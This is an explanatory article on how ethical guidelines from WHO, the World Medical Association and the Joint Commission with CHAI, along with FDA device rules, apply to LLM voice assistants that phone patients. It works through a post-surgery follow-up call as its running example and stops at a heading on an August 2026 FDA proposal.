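# Ethical guidelines for large language models in health care, and how voice assistants for patients can meet them

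## What is a voice assistant for patients, and who is responsible for which part of it?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model trained on very large amounts of text to produce language in reply to an input. Health services use LLMs to write up consultations, draft answers to patients' messages and, increasingly, talk with patients aloud. Medical associations, international bodies and accreditors have responded with ethical guidelines for their use in health care, which deal mostly with accuracy, privacy, consent and human oversight.

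A voice assistant for patients is a system built on an LLM that holds a spoken conversation with a patient or carer, by phone or through a device. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) contrasts such systems with older chatbots, which follow a fixed script. An LLM composes new sentences to fit what the patient has just said, so the assistant can ask about a vague or contradictory answer, but nobody has read those sentences before the patient hears them.

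Clinics already use these assistants on a large scale. The company Vocca handles over a million calls a month for 15,000 practitioners, according to *Vocca Raises $20M for Specialty-Specific AI Phone Agents* (Pennic, 2026). In December 2026, the Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina was extending a voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites, after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026). That figure measures nurses' workload, and the drop is good news only if the calls that still went directly to a nurse were the ones that needed to.

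A voice assistant for patients might phone people after a knee replacement, ask about their pain, wound and medicines, and pass worrying answers to a nurse. Calls like these are older than LLMs. In 2019, Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing launched an automated system that phoned orthopaedic patients after surgery. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted System in Postoperative Follow-up of Orthopedic Patients* compared 270 patients the system called with 2,656 earlier patients called by staff. An LLM can also handle answers that a script doesn't cover.

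### One spoken exchange, step by step

Suppose the assistant calls a patient five days after she went home from surgery and asks how her leg feels. She replies that her calf is sore and that the stairs left her short of breath. Together, these symptoms may mean that a clot has formed in her leg and travelled to her lungs. Her reply is a red flag, meaning something a patient says that calls for prompt human attention.

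Adams and colleagues describe a design in which, before the call, an LLM summarises the patient's health record and earlier conversations and draws up a list of tasks. For this patient, the list might include a pain score, a question about the wound and a reminder about her blood thinner.

Software has to work out when the patient has finished speaking. It usually does this with voice activity detection, which tracks the loudness of the incoming audio and treats a long enough silence as the end of a turn. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (Jiang, Fu and Zhu, 2026) uses half a second as a representative setting. A bad phone line can produce the same silence, causing the assistant to interrupt her. After the turn ends, speech recognition turns the audio into text.

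The LLM receives that text together with other material:

- standing instructions from the company that built the product, for example never to change a dose;
- the conversation so far;
- whatever the system has retrieved from her record.

The model uses all this to draft a reply. It may also command other software, for example to book an appointment or transfer the call.

A careful system checks a draft reply before the patient hears it. In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Hippocratic AI, does this in Polaris, a product that has handled more than ten million patient calls by the company's count. A core model conducts the conversation, and over thirty supervisor models each do a narrow job, such as identifying a medicine, spotting an overdose, verifying the caller's identity or deciding whether a case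 needs a human. Some guide the core model as it talks, while others work in the background and can delay a sensitive action until they finish. When the assistant books an appointment, another check confirms in the scheduling system that the booking exists and corrects any mismatch during the call. The company justifies this redundancy by arguing that long conversations strain a model's attention, so relying on one model creates a single point of failure.

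On the phone, any check that must finish before the reply lengthens the silence the patient hears. Polaris's core model typically begins its answer after about 0.4 seconds, so there is little time for such checks.

In the knee-replacement call, a check for red flags should catch the calf pain and breathlessness even if the core model has drafted a kind remark about resting the leg. The system then escalates the call by passing the conversation to a human who can act on it. Speech synthesis converts the approved text to speech, telling the patient that a nurse is coming on the line.

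The call leaves a record, which can include the audio, a transcript, a summary and a completed form. In Polaris, one model fills in the form during the call from a partial transcript, and another reconciles it with the whole conversation afterwards. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon's phone agents can pass on what they have gathered when they transfer a patient to staff. This spares the patient from repeating herself, but the nurse can receive a mistake in the record before speaking to her.

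Engineers call this chain of recognition, LLM and synthesis a cascade. Newer systems use a single model that takes in audio and produces audio. Jiang and colleagues say these models respond with less delay and keep information that a transcript loses. That information could matter a good deal here, because a transcript doesn't show whether a patient gasped out a sentence or spoke it easily.

So far the evidence for that advantage is thin. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two models that take in audio directly, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, with cascades built on the same underlying LLMs. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade. Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its cascade, but the cascades did better in background noise. Both models retained information about the manner of speaking but did not use it. The paper attributes this to training rather than design,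 so later models may well improve. Cascades are also not necessarily slow, since *X-Talk* (2025) presents one that replies in under a second.

A cascade makes an assistant easier to supervise because the LLM's input and output are both text. A check can compare the transcript of the patient's speech with the reply before it is spoken. With a direct model, the developer has to produce a transcript separately, and it may not match what the model responded to.

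### Why a fluent answer can be false

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. Human trainers then rank its replies, and further training makes it favour the kind that people rate highly. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), the World Health Organization's (WHO) guidance on generative AI, concludes that language models "merely predict the next word". Next-word prediction does explain their characteristic fault, which is to produce sentences that are likely but false, though "merely" understates what models built this way can now do.

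A hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no basis in the source it should rest on. Suppose the patient asks how much of her blood thinner to take, and the hospital's discharge letter does not give the dose. Text about knee replacements often includes doses, so the model can easily produce a plausible one. That dose may be right for most patients but wrong for her. Developers can reduce hallucinations by training a model to respond that the information is missing and by giving it the right document, but the model can still misinterpret the document or add information that isn't in it.

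Wrong answers are hard for a caller to notice. WHO observes that many users accept such answers uncritically because they sound authoritative, and Adams and colleagues see a particular danger in phone calls that seem highly authentic. A caller also has no text to reread.

Wrong answers can come from errors in the input as well as from hallucination. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that many apparent reasoning errors begin with a misheard medicine or a swapped digit, and that improving the LLM alone may just make it "more fluent at rationalizing incorrect inputs".

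### Four uses, and what is at stake in each

How much harm a false or misdirected answer does depends on what the assistant is for.

| Use | In the knee-replacement call | What a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Booking and other administration | Moving a physiotherapy appointment | A missed visit, which staff can usually put right |
| Reminders and questionnaires | Asking for a pain score; reminding the patient about her blood thinner | A skipped dose, or a worsening wound that no one follows up |
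| Health information | Explaining how long swelling usually lasts | False reassurance, or needless alarm |
| Advice or triage | Telling this patient whether her swelling needs a doctor today | Late treatment of a clot or an infection |

Adams and colleagues rank scheduling and billing as low risk, reminders and preventive outreach as moderate, and medical advice, triage and support for clinical decisions as high. They give health information no tier of its own, but they group "general health education" with the lower-risk functions when they discuss how to test assistants. That grouping is reasonable for a general account of how knees heal, but harder to defend when a patient asks about swelling because her own leg has just swollen. A conversation can move from one to the other in a single sentence.

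Amazon limits its phone agents to tasks near the top of the table. According to Kayser, Amazon Connect Health books appointments, takes requests for repeat prescriptions and answers routine questions. Amazon says the product gives no clinical advice and transfers callers who raise an urgent concern, grow frustrated or ask for a person. These limited tasks still include a clinical element, because the system has to recognise which concerns are urgent.

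The same is true of the knee-replacement assistant, and more so. Its maker might describe it as a questionnaire by phone, but someone has to decide which answers a nurse should hear about now and which can wait. If the assistant does this, it is performing a small act of triage. The product's intended use, meaning the task, users and setting for which a company offers it, is therefore important. It affects what evidence the product needs and its legal status, including whether the law treats it as a medical device.

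### Developer, provider and deployer

WHO divides responsibility among three roles. The developer builds the underlying model. The provider turns that model into a product by training it further, building it into a larger system or adding components that constrain its output. The deployer uses the product with patients. In American health care, "provider" usually means a clinician or a hospital, but a hospital that buys an assistant is a deployer in WHO's scheme.

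In the knee-replacement example, the developer is the technology company that trained the LLM. The provider is a health software company, which writes the standing instructions, connects the model to patient records, adds the check for red flags and sells the assistant. The deployer is the hospital that performed the operations. It chooses which patients the assistant calls, agrees which answers count as worrying and employs the nurse who takes the escalated calls.

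If the assistant fails to get help for a patient with calf pain and breathlessness, the cause could lie with the LLM's developer, the assistant's provider or the hospital that deployed it. The LLM may have misread a plain statement, the provider may have left breathlessness out of its check, or the hospital may have had nobody on the nurse's line that Sunday. WHO expects "disagreement and tension" over who is responsible, but holds that each party is best placed to deal with certain risks. Developers can improve training data and design for accuracy, while deployers can keep the assistant out of unsuitable settings and warn patients about known errors. The deployer remains responsible even when the developer and the provider have done their work well because, as WHO points out, a model's output can change over time and people use products in ways their makers did not anticipate.

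One organisation may hold more than one role, or all three, which WHO calls vertical integration. Amazon comes close to holding all three. It is a provider because it sells Connect Health to hospitals. Since 2023 it has also owned One Medical, a chain of primary care clinics whose clinical teams help Amazon's engineers develop and evaluate AI tools. When One Medical uses such a tool with its own patients, Amazon is also the deployer. Kayser does not report whose model runs the phone agents. If it is one of Amazon's own, a single company trained the model, built the product and can use it in its own clinics. That makes it easier to tell who is responsible for a failure, but it removes the outside customer who might have asked difficult questions before buying.

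Voice assistants also involve companies that WHO's scheme does not single out. A cascade may combine one firm's speech recognition with another's LLM and a third's synthetic voice, and the calls run over a telephony supplier's system. In its advice to family doctors' practices on virtual receptionists, NHS North East London (2026) notes that the telephony supplier and the receptionist supplier will share responsibility for fixing problems. It suggests that practices settle the arrangements in advance, including what happens to patients' calls if the system fails.

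### Guideline, law, standard and certification

What each of these parties must do depends partly on the kind of document that states the duty. A guideline is a published statement of what ought to be done, and it is binding only if a law, contract, professional rule or accreditor adopts it. WHO's guidance is a guideline. So is the advice from NHS North East London that practices should keep other ways of reaching them open for patients who struggle with automated systems. A practice that closed them would be ignoring advice, but whether it also broke the law would depend on equality legislation.

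A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and courts or regulators enforce it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, applies to a hospital that records a patient's voice, regardless of the hospital's own policy.

A technical standard is a detailed specification that experts agree on through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 62304, for example, sets out how to develop and maintain medical device software. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it.

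Certification is a written confirmation, usually from an independent body, that an organisation or product has met a named standard or set of criteria. Its value depends on what the assessors examined. For example, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means that an auditor was satisfied with how a provider manages information security, but it is not evidence that the provider's assistant will recognise calf pain and breathlessness as an emergency.

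## Which ethical guidelines apply, and what force do they have?

A hospital whose voice assistant phones patients has three main sets of ethical guidelines to consider, issued by WHO, the world federation of medical associations and the main accreditor of American hospitals. Researchers have also proposed frameworks. None of these binds the hospital or its supplier until a law, a contract or another body's rules adopt it.

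### WHO's six principles and its guidance on generative AI

In September 2019, WHO convened a group of experts in ethics, law, human rights and digital technology, along with officials from health ministries, to consider the growing use of AI in health care. Their first guidance appeared in June 2021, after eighteen months of deliberation according to WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*. It sets out six principles:

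- Protect autonomy. People stay in control of medical decisions and understand what part AI plays in their care. Data protection law and valid informed consent keep their information confidential.
- Promote human well-being, safety and the public interest. Designers meet regulatory requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy in a well-defined use. Nobody uses AI where it causes harm that another method would avoid.
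- Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility. Organisations publish enough about a system before deployment for the public to debate it, and explain it in terms that each audience can follow.
- Foster responsibility and accountability. People supervise the system at set points, and anyone whom its decisions harm can question them and seek redress.
- Ensure inclusiveness and equity. The system is open to people whatever their age, income, ethnicity or ability, and someone monitors whether it serves particular groups worse.
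- Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable. Its use fits with the long-term health of the environment, workplaces and the health system itself.

The rule about avoidable harm applies no matter how much time an assistant saves. If nurses who phone patients after a knee replacement catch blood clots that the assistant misses, the hospital should keep having nurses make those calls.

WHO later acknowledged that in 2021 the experts had no evidence that generative AI would reach clinics so soon. The 2024 guidance fills that gap by covering "large multi-modal models", WHO's term for general-purpose models that can take in more than one kind of data, among which it includes LLMs. Twenty experts from all of WHO's regions met every two weeks for about four months. They mapped uses and risks, searched the literature and agreed on recommendations by consensus. They worded each one to suit many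 countries and legal systems, which helps to explain why so many are broad. HIFA's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* (2024) reproduces the announcement, in which WHO counts more than 40 recommendations.

The recommendations cover a model's development, its conversion into a product and its use with patients. During development, WHO wants developers to assess the risks to people's data before processing it, disclose what data they trained on, and involve patients and clinicians from the start. They should also pay a living wage to the workers who label and screen training data, and reduce the energy their models consume. To find faults early, WHO suggests "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour in realistic conditions, and a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that the system has failed and works backwards to the cause.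 A pre-mortem for the knee-replacement assistant might begin by imagining that a patient died of a clot two days after a call the system had marked as routine.

WHO's recommendations on turning a model into a health product are addressed mostly to governments. It says they should assign a regulator to assess and approve such products, require impact assessments that independent auditors check before and after launch, and allow unapproved tools for clinical decisions only in authorised trials. WHO also suggests that consumer protection law could stop a model from using phrases such as "I think" or "I suggest", because they encourage people to credit it with human qualities. That risk is probably greater on the phone, where a humanlike voice speaks the words.

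WHO's guidance classes a company that builds a voice assistant as a provider, but its summary of who should do what lists actions for developers and deployers and none for providers. If the government where the company operates has not legislated, the company has little to work from beyond the six principles.

The instructions are clearer for hospitals, which should not put warnings about known errors in the fine print and should, in some circumstances, suspend the system even if no law requires it. Governments should require independent audits after any large-scale release and have the results published, with separate figures for groups such as older or disabled people. Such an audit could show that the knee-replacement assistant misses more red flags in patients over eighty.

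WHO cannot enforce these guidelines and relies on its member states, many of which have done little so far. *WHO warns Europe's AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of countries in WHO's European Region use AI diagnostics, but only one in twelve has a strategy to govern them. These figures cover diagnostic tools, but a government with no strategy for those is unlikely to have one for phone assistants.

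WHO also promised to update the 2024 guidance as the technology changed. In May 2026, its web page on AI for health still listed the 2021 and 2024 documents and no revised edition. Two newer WHO publications could be mistaken for a revision. In January, Pujari (2026) announced "updated guidelines" in *Responsible AI @ WHO*, but these govern how WHO's own staff use AI at work. In September, WHO (2026) published recommendations on the ethical review of health research involving AI. A hospital running a trial of a voice assistant would need them, but they do not replace the guidance on everyday use.

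One line in the staff rules is relevant to voice assistants. In an entry that Pujari (2026) posted, WHO allows staff to use virtual assistants to give health information to the public, but not to use AI for medical advice that no health professional has verified. This rule is clearer than most of the 2024 recommendations. The 2024 document also draws its evidence from GPT-4 and other models of that time, so its remarks on what models cannot do are more outdated than its division of duties.

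### The World Medical Association's statement

Doctors have their own guideline, the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*. The General Assembly of the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted it in Porto in October 2025. The statement mentions "lessons learned from early deployments" but names no studies. Its authority rests more on the profession's agreement about its own ethics than on a review of evidence.

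The association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", meaning AI that supports human judgement without replacing it. Its central rule is "physician-in-the-loop", under which a licensed physician reviews AI outputs and has final authority over them before they affect care. The statement is addressed first to physicians, but also to other health professionals, hospitals, developers, regulators and insurers.

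The statement's requirements depend on the task. The full set of principles covers clinical care and research, while administrative uses need only be responsible and have "appropriate human oversight". An assistant that only reschedules appointments would come under the lighter requirement. The full principles would apply to the knee-replacement assistant because it asks about wounds and medicines, and its questions affect whether a nurse intervenes.

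Before clinical deployment, the World Medical Association requires an assessment of the system's effects on ethics and equity, tailored to the setting and population. Before widespread adoption, it also calls for testing in real use to show that the system performs consistently, helps clinically and is easy to use. Monitoring must continue afterward, because performance can drift as clinical practice changes or as the system is used with patients unlike those in its training data. Clinicians must also keep the skills to work without the system, and hospitals should give them documented procedures for when it fails. In the example, this means keeping a current list of patients due for a call and making sure nurses still know what to ask them.

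Under the statement, patients may dispute an AI recommendation and seek redress, and "where feasible" they may refuse AI and ask for an assessment by people alone. When full technical understanding is impractical, the association accepts "consent for governance", in which patients rely on doctors, institutions and regulators to protect their interests. Insurers and authorities should not require doctors to use AI in order to be licensed or paid.

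The World Medical Association's statement on AI uses the word "must" throughout, but the association cannot discipline doctors or fine suppliers. National medical associations can adopt the statement's wording in their own codes, and the bodies that license doctors may then apply it. The association's best-known text, the Declaration of Helsinki on medical research, gained influence in much this way, and research ethics committees and many national rules now refer to it. The AI statement could gain influence the same way, but it is only a year old.

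### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), is the most practical of these documents for a hospital manager. The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals. CHAI has spent several years working with health systems, technology companies and patient groups to turn general AI frameworks into advice for health care.

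To prepare the guidance, the Joint Commission met industry representatives in September 2024, surveyed the hospitals and health systems it accredits, and reviewed existing frameworks, including CHAI's own and the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. The Joint Commission and CHAI call the result "initial" and "high-level". They wrote it for organisations that use AI, and say it is not meant to direct how companies develop tools or to validate those tools. A supplier therefore cannot cite it as evidence that its assistant works. The guidance lists patient communication among the uses of AI in its scope, so it covers voice assistants for patients.

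It has seven elements:

1. Policies on AI, and a structure to govern its use
2. Privacy for patients, and openness with them about AI
3. Secure storage of data, with limits on what others may do with it
4. Regular checks on how well each tool is working
5. Voluntary reports of safety events, without the hospital's name
6. A process for finding and reducing risks and biases
7. Training for clinicians and other staff

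Before signing anything for the knee-replacement assistant, the hospital would need a governance structure, led by someone with suitable technical expertise, to oversee the purchase and keep the board informed. The hospital would ask the supplier how it had tested the assistant for this particular use, which biases it had looked for and in which patients, and whether it was willing to test or adjust the product on a sample resembling the hospital's own patients.

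The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI also suggest that the hospital consider using its data agreement to state exactly what the supplier may do with any data it receives, forbid the supplier to re-identify patients, and reserve the right to audit the supplier and penalise breaches.

Once the calls begin, how much monitoring a tool needs depends on how close it is to decisions about care and what could happen if it performed badly. The hospital should therefore check the knee-replacement assistant often, but could check a tool for routine paperwork only periodically. The supplier has to tell the hospital about updates to the underlying model, because they might require an extra check. The nurses who take escalated calls need training in the assistant's weaknesses. If the assistant misses a red flag, staff should record the event as they would any other threat to patient safety,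 even if the patient is not harmed. Where appropriate, the hospital should then send a de-identified account to an outside body that can alert others.

The AI guidance does not add to the requirements for Joint Commission accreditation, which matters a great deal to American hospitals, partly because it can help them qualify for payment by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The two organisations planned to follow the guidance with practical "playbooks" and a voluntary certification. Some of the guidance's firmest wording restates existing law, such as the instruction that all uses of patient information must comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. A hospital that ignores this instruction can face penalties under HIPAA, not under the guidance.

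### Academic frameworks from 2026

Researchers proposed further frameworks in 2026, including a risk-tiered scheme in *BMJ Health and Care Informatics* and the Health CARE-AI Framework. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), presents a framework for systems that people use without a clinician to ask about symptoms, medicines or their mental health. In the United States, HIPAA generally does not protect those conversations, although a system's sympathetic tone may lead users to assume that the privacy rules of a doctor's office apply.

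Liu and Liu sort the problems into six areas: privacy, accuracy, equity, transparency, the relationship between people and AI, and regulation. They begin with the four traditional principles of biomedical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly) and derive specific controls from each. The amount of oversight depends on how serious and urgent a mistake could be, whether the harm is reversible, how readily the user can act on the answer and how many people use the system. The knee-replacement assistant would probably rank high on severity, urgency and irreversibility, because a clot in the lungs can kill within hours.

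A system's demonstrated abilities would determine its risk tier, and certification would depend on that tier. A company could not avoid scrutiny by marketing a symptom-triage tool as a wellness product. The framework also sets four levels of consent, based on how sensitive the information a person discloses is. In a crisis, the system offers help immediately, without stopping to ask for consent.

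To show how this would work, Liu and Liu describe an imaginary mental health service for people aged 13 to 25, which has more than a million users a month and falls into the highest tier. Before launch, the company must test it on crisis scenarios and check whether its answers change unfairly with a user's age, gender or language. After a critical failure, the company disables the feature responsible within 24 hours where technically feasible and notifies regulators within 72 hours where the law requires it. An independent board then looks for the cause.

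These duties are much more exact than anything in the WHO or World Medical Association documents, but they are untried. Liu and Liu distinguish proposals that rest on evidence from those that express an ethical commitment and those that describe a design nobody has yet validated. They put the routes for enforcing certification in the last group. No reliable figures exist for what certification and audits would cost. Large technology companies could probably afford them, but hospitals and start-ups might struggle. Liu and Liu suggest that insurers, app stores and purchasers could enforce the scheme by refusing uncertified products, though nothing obliges them to do so.

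### How far the guidelines deal with speech

The JMIR framework covers only text. Liu and Liu explain that other kinds of input raise further problems, including how to protect biometric data, new types of failure and the chance that a system will use one kind of data to infer sensitive facts about another. They conclude that systems using these inputs need separate validation and changes to consent, accountability and monitoring. The knee-replacement assistant is outside the framework's scope both because it uses voice and because a hospital deploys it, with a nurse as backup.

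WHO's definition of a multi-modal model is wide enough to include one that takes in audio directly. WHO warns that speech recognition may be less accurate for people with speech impairments, and lists transcription among the sources of serious error in clerical work. It does not attach a test of speech recognition to either warning.

The World Medical Association's statement mentions voice recordings only as an example of the data that AI systems gather about clinicians. The association wants clinicians to know in advance what a system collects and who will have access to it, and forbids using such data to punish them. The statement therefore explicitly protects recordings of a nurse's voice on an escalated call, while the patient's voice on the same call is covered only by a general clause that extends the safeguards to patient data.

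The guidance from the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI does not mention speech, although its scope includes patient communication. Its instruction to test tools on the populations they serve still applies to phone calls. For knee-replacement patients, a proper test would include older voices, hearing loss, local accents and poor phone connections. Even extensive testing with typed questions would not show whether an assistant recognises the words "short of breath" when a breathless person says them.

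### Where the documents agree and where they part

The table summarises what each document asks for on accuracy, privacy, consent and oversight.

| Document | Accuracy | Privacy | Consent | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2021 principles | Meet requirements for a well-defined use | Confidentiality under data protection law | Valid informed consent | People control medical decisions |
| WHO, 2024 guidance | Regulator assesses and approves | Legal protection for what users enter | Tell users that a machine produced the content | Independent audits after release |
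| World Medical Association | Real-world validation before wide use | Strict safeguards; removal of data where feasible | Inform patients; refusal where feasible | Physician reviews outputs before they shape care |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Local checks, scaled to risk | HIPAA, encryption, limits in contracts | Notify when appropriate; consent where relevant | Hospital governance structure; board informed |
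| Liu and Liu | Certification by tier of risk | Retention limits by sensitivity | Four levels of consent | Handover to people; independent audits |

All the organisations and researchers expect someone to test a system before patients depend on it and, at least in the more recent documents, to keep checking it afterwards. They want patients to know that AI is involved and want evidence on whether it serves some groups worse than others. None of them holds the software responsible for what happens.

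The guidelines differ over who should supervise. A follow-up service run by nurses and overseen by a hospital committee would easily meet the American guidance, but it might not satisfy the World Medical Association, which reserves final authority for a physician.

The guidelines also differ over whether duties should depend on risk. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI scale monitoring to risk, and Liu and Liu scale certification to it. WHO says that human rights and ethical obligations apply whatever the level of risk, and warns that a risk-based scheme may overlook a system that seems harmless. Even a booking assistant may face a possible emergency, for example when a patient calling to move her physiotherapy appointment mentions that she can't catch her breath. The two approaches are compatible if rights set a minimum and risk determines how much further testing is needed.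 Every assistant would then have to protect callers' privacy and tell them they are talking to a machine, but only higher-risk ones would need clinical trials.

The disagreement over whether reporting should be compulsory and public is harder to settle. The American guidance favours voluntary reports that conceal the hospital's identity, on the grounds that this spreads lessons quickly without a regulatory burden that could hold back innovation. WHO wants mandatory audits with published results. It judged a voluntary approach "likely to be neither sufficient nor sustainable" when discussing a government's agreement with technology companies to have their models evaluated voluntarily. Hospitals may well report more near misses if they can do so in confidence. But confidential reports don't help another hospital that is about to buy the same assistant, unless the body collecting them names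 the product. The two systems could run side by side, with confidential reports for near misses and published audits for the overall failure rate.

### Are principles too vague to check?

Much of the wording in these guidelines is too vague to test, as is a supplier's promise that its assistant protects autonomy. The World Medical Association allows patients to refuse AI "where feasible", and the Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to notify patients "when appropriate". The organisation being judged usually decides what is feasible or appropriate.

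Yang and Xu (2026), in *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, call principles such as fairness and transparency "foundational", but argue that existing frameworks often treat them as properties to secure before deployment. In their view, many of the risks develop later, as people come to rely on a system in routine use. Trust then depends on the institution that endorses the system as well as on the system's accuracy. Responsibility becomes unclear when an LLM's summary stands between patient and clinician. People who find health information hard to interpret are also the least able to question what they hear.

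This could happen with the knee-replacement assistant. At first, the nurse may ring back every patient who reports more than mild pain. Six months later, she may trust the assistant's summary and ring only the patients it has marked. Patients may also take an uneventful call from the hospital as a sign that they are recovering well. Both changes could happen without any change to the model, and no test before launch would have revealed them.

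Yang and Xu make a conceptual argument without data of their own, so it is still unclear how often such habits form and how much harm they do. They write about systems that support communication, in which a person still makes the decisions. The argument seems at least as strong for an assistant that conducts whole conversations alone, since fewer people are in a position to notice a mistake.

Their criticism is only partly fair to the guidelines described here. WHO devotes a stage to deployment, and the other two organisations require monitoring after launch, but most of that monitoring concerns the tool's performance. Yang and Xu also want hospitals to monitor how staff and patients rely on the tool, and to keep records of what the LLM produced and what clinicians changed. The World Medical Association comes close by calling for mechanisms that track AI recommendations and how they relate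 to final clinical decisions.

Both objections can be answered by translating principles into tests and duties, which makes them useful. Liu and Liu agree that the ethics of health LLMs must "move beyond general principles", and they try to do so in their framework. They use the principle of avoiding harm to derive requirements to detect crises, block dangerous combinations of medicines and reduce hallucinations. They use the principle of justice to derive a comparison of how often different groups of users receive unsafe guidance and how often the system succeeds in getting them help in a crisis.

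The same method works for WHO's principle of safety in the knee-replacement call, and an outsider could check each step. The hospital's surgeons first agree on a list of red flags, including calf pain with breathlessness. The supplier then hires people to play patients who mention these symptoms in ordinary, roundabout language over poor phone lines, and counts how many of the calls the assistant escalates. The hospital names the person who must answer an escalated call, sets a time limit and makes sure the arrangement also works on Sundays.

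The hospital can also measure how much nurses rely on the assistant by counting how often they disagree with its judgement that a call was routine. If they disagree less over time, the assistant may have improved or the nurses may have stopped checking, so someone has to listen again to a sample of the calls that nobody questioned.

Translating a principle into a threshold or measure still requires judgement. An assistant that escalates every sore leg will miss few clots but overwhelm the nurse, and the principle of safety does not specify when to escalate. Two hospitals could choose different thresholds and both claim to follow WHO guidance. Writing the threshold down lets patients, clinicians and regulators see it and object. A badly chosen measure can also defeat the purpose of the principle. Liu and Liu warn against judging a consent process only by how many people complete it, and also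 want to know whether users understood what they agreed to and how many gave up.

A hospital can also write specific duties into a contract. WHO recommends that governments use their purchasing power in this way, and lists quality assurance, risk assessment and external audits among the terms they can require. It says such terms could be critical in countries that have neither a relevant law nor a regulator with the means to act. A hospital buying the knee-replacement assistant could require that it escalate a stated share of red flags in an agreed test, and that the supplier repeat the test after each update and open its records to an auditor. A supplier that failed to meet these terms would be in breach of contract, even though the principle behind them is not itself binding.

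## When does the law treat a voice assistant as a medical device?

A supplier also has duties under medical device law if its assistant counts as a device, which depends mainly on the assistant's intended use. American law defines a device partly as a product intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. An assistant sold for checking on surgical patients can therefore be a device even if a general chatbot that uses the same LLM is not.

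A voice assistant can count as a medical device even if its supplier's product description is modest. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, also considers a product's advertising, its user interface and what the software does, according to *General Wellness* (2026).

Device status places duties on the manufacturer, which for a voice assistant is usually the company that WHO calls the provider. In the United States, the manufacturer must register with the FDA, follow labelling rules, run a quality system and report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused. Many devices also need the FDA's permission before sale, which a company can seek in three main ways:

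- A 510(k) submission argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
- A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no such equivalent.
- Premarket approval is for the highest-risk class and demands the most evidence.

The FDA can also choose not to enforce these requirements for a kind of software that may legally be a device, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. A hospital therefore can't assume that the FDA has checked such a product just because it is on the market.

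### The two FDA guidances of January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA issued new versions of two guidance documents that help companies work out whether their software is a medical device. It reissued one of them, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), with a minor correction on 29 January. Neither document is binding, but both explain how the FDA interprets exemptions that Congress wrote into law in 2016.

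Software that supports clinical decisions escapes device status only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
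4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The last two criteria explain why the exemption covers software for professionals. A trained person can reject a recommendation before it affects the patient. The FDA worries that this protection fails when time is short, because people under pressure tend to follow automated suggestions or overlook problems the system hasn't flagged. It therefore holds that software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, even when a professional uses it.

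A patient usually can't review the basis for a medical recommendation. The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A voice assistant that tells a patient what to do about her swollen leg therefore doesn't qualify for this exemption, even if it explains its advice well.

Sending the recommendation to a nurse instead doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Nurses count as health care professionals under the guidance, and a plain summary of the patient's answers resembles the reports that the FDA exempts. But the FDA treats software as a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. A warning that a patient may have a clot in her lungs looks much like one of those alerts.

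The first criterion matters for assistants that work directly from audio. For example, the FDA treats software as a device if it diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences, because it analyses a signal. Turning speech into text for a conversation probably doesn't count, since the purpose is not to measure the body. An assistant that judged breathlessness from the patient's voice would be much closer to the bronchitis example. Detecting such symptoms might make direct audio models safer, but it could also bring them under stricter regulation.

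The other guidance covers products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and pose little risk. They may help people with fitness, sleep or weight, or with lifestyle choices that are widely accepted as helpful in living with a chronic disease. The FDA does not intend to examine whether these products are devices. This policy does not apply to products that give guidance on medical treatment or issue alerts that recommend a specific clinical action. When a reading is outside the usual range, a product may tell the user that seeing a professional could help, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

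An assistant that encourages people to take a daily walk could fit this policy, but one that asks about a surgical wound could not. If a caller tells the walking assistant that she has chest pain, the safe response is to advise her to call an ambulance, but under a literal reading of the policy, that advice is an alert recommending clinical action. The FDA would be unlikely to object to a general emergency message, but more likely to object to a feature designed to detect emergencies.

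The FDA's January guidances did not change the basic position for assistants that advise patients. The law firm Honigman, in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, describes them as adding flexibility in certain areas without rewriting existing policy, although some commentators took them as a sign of broad deregulation.

### What the FDA proposed in August 2026

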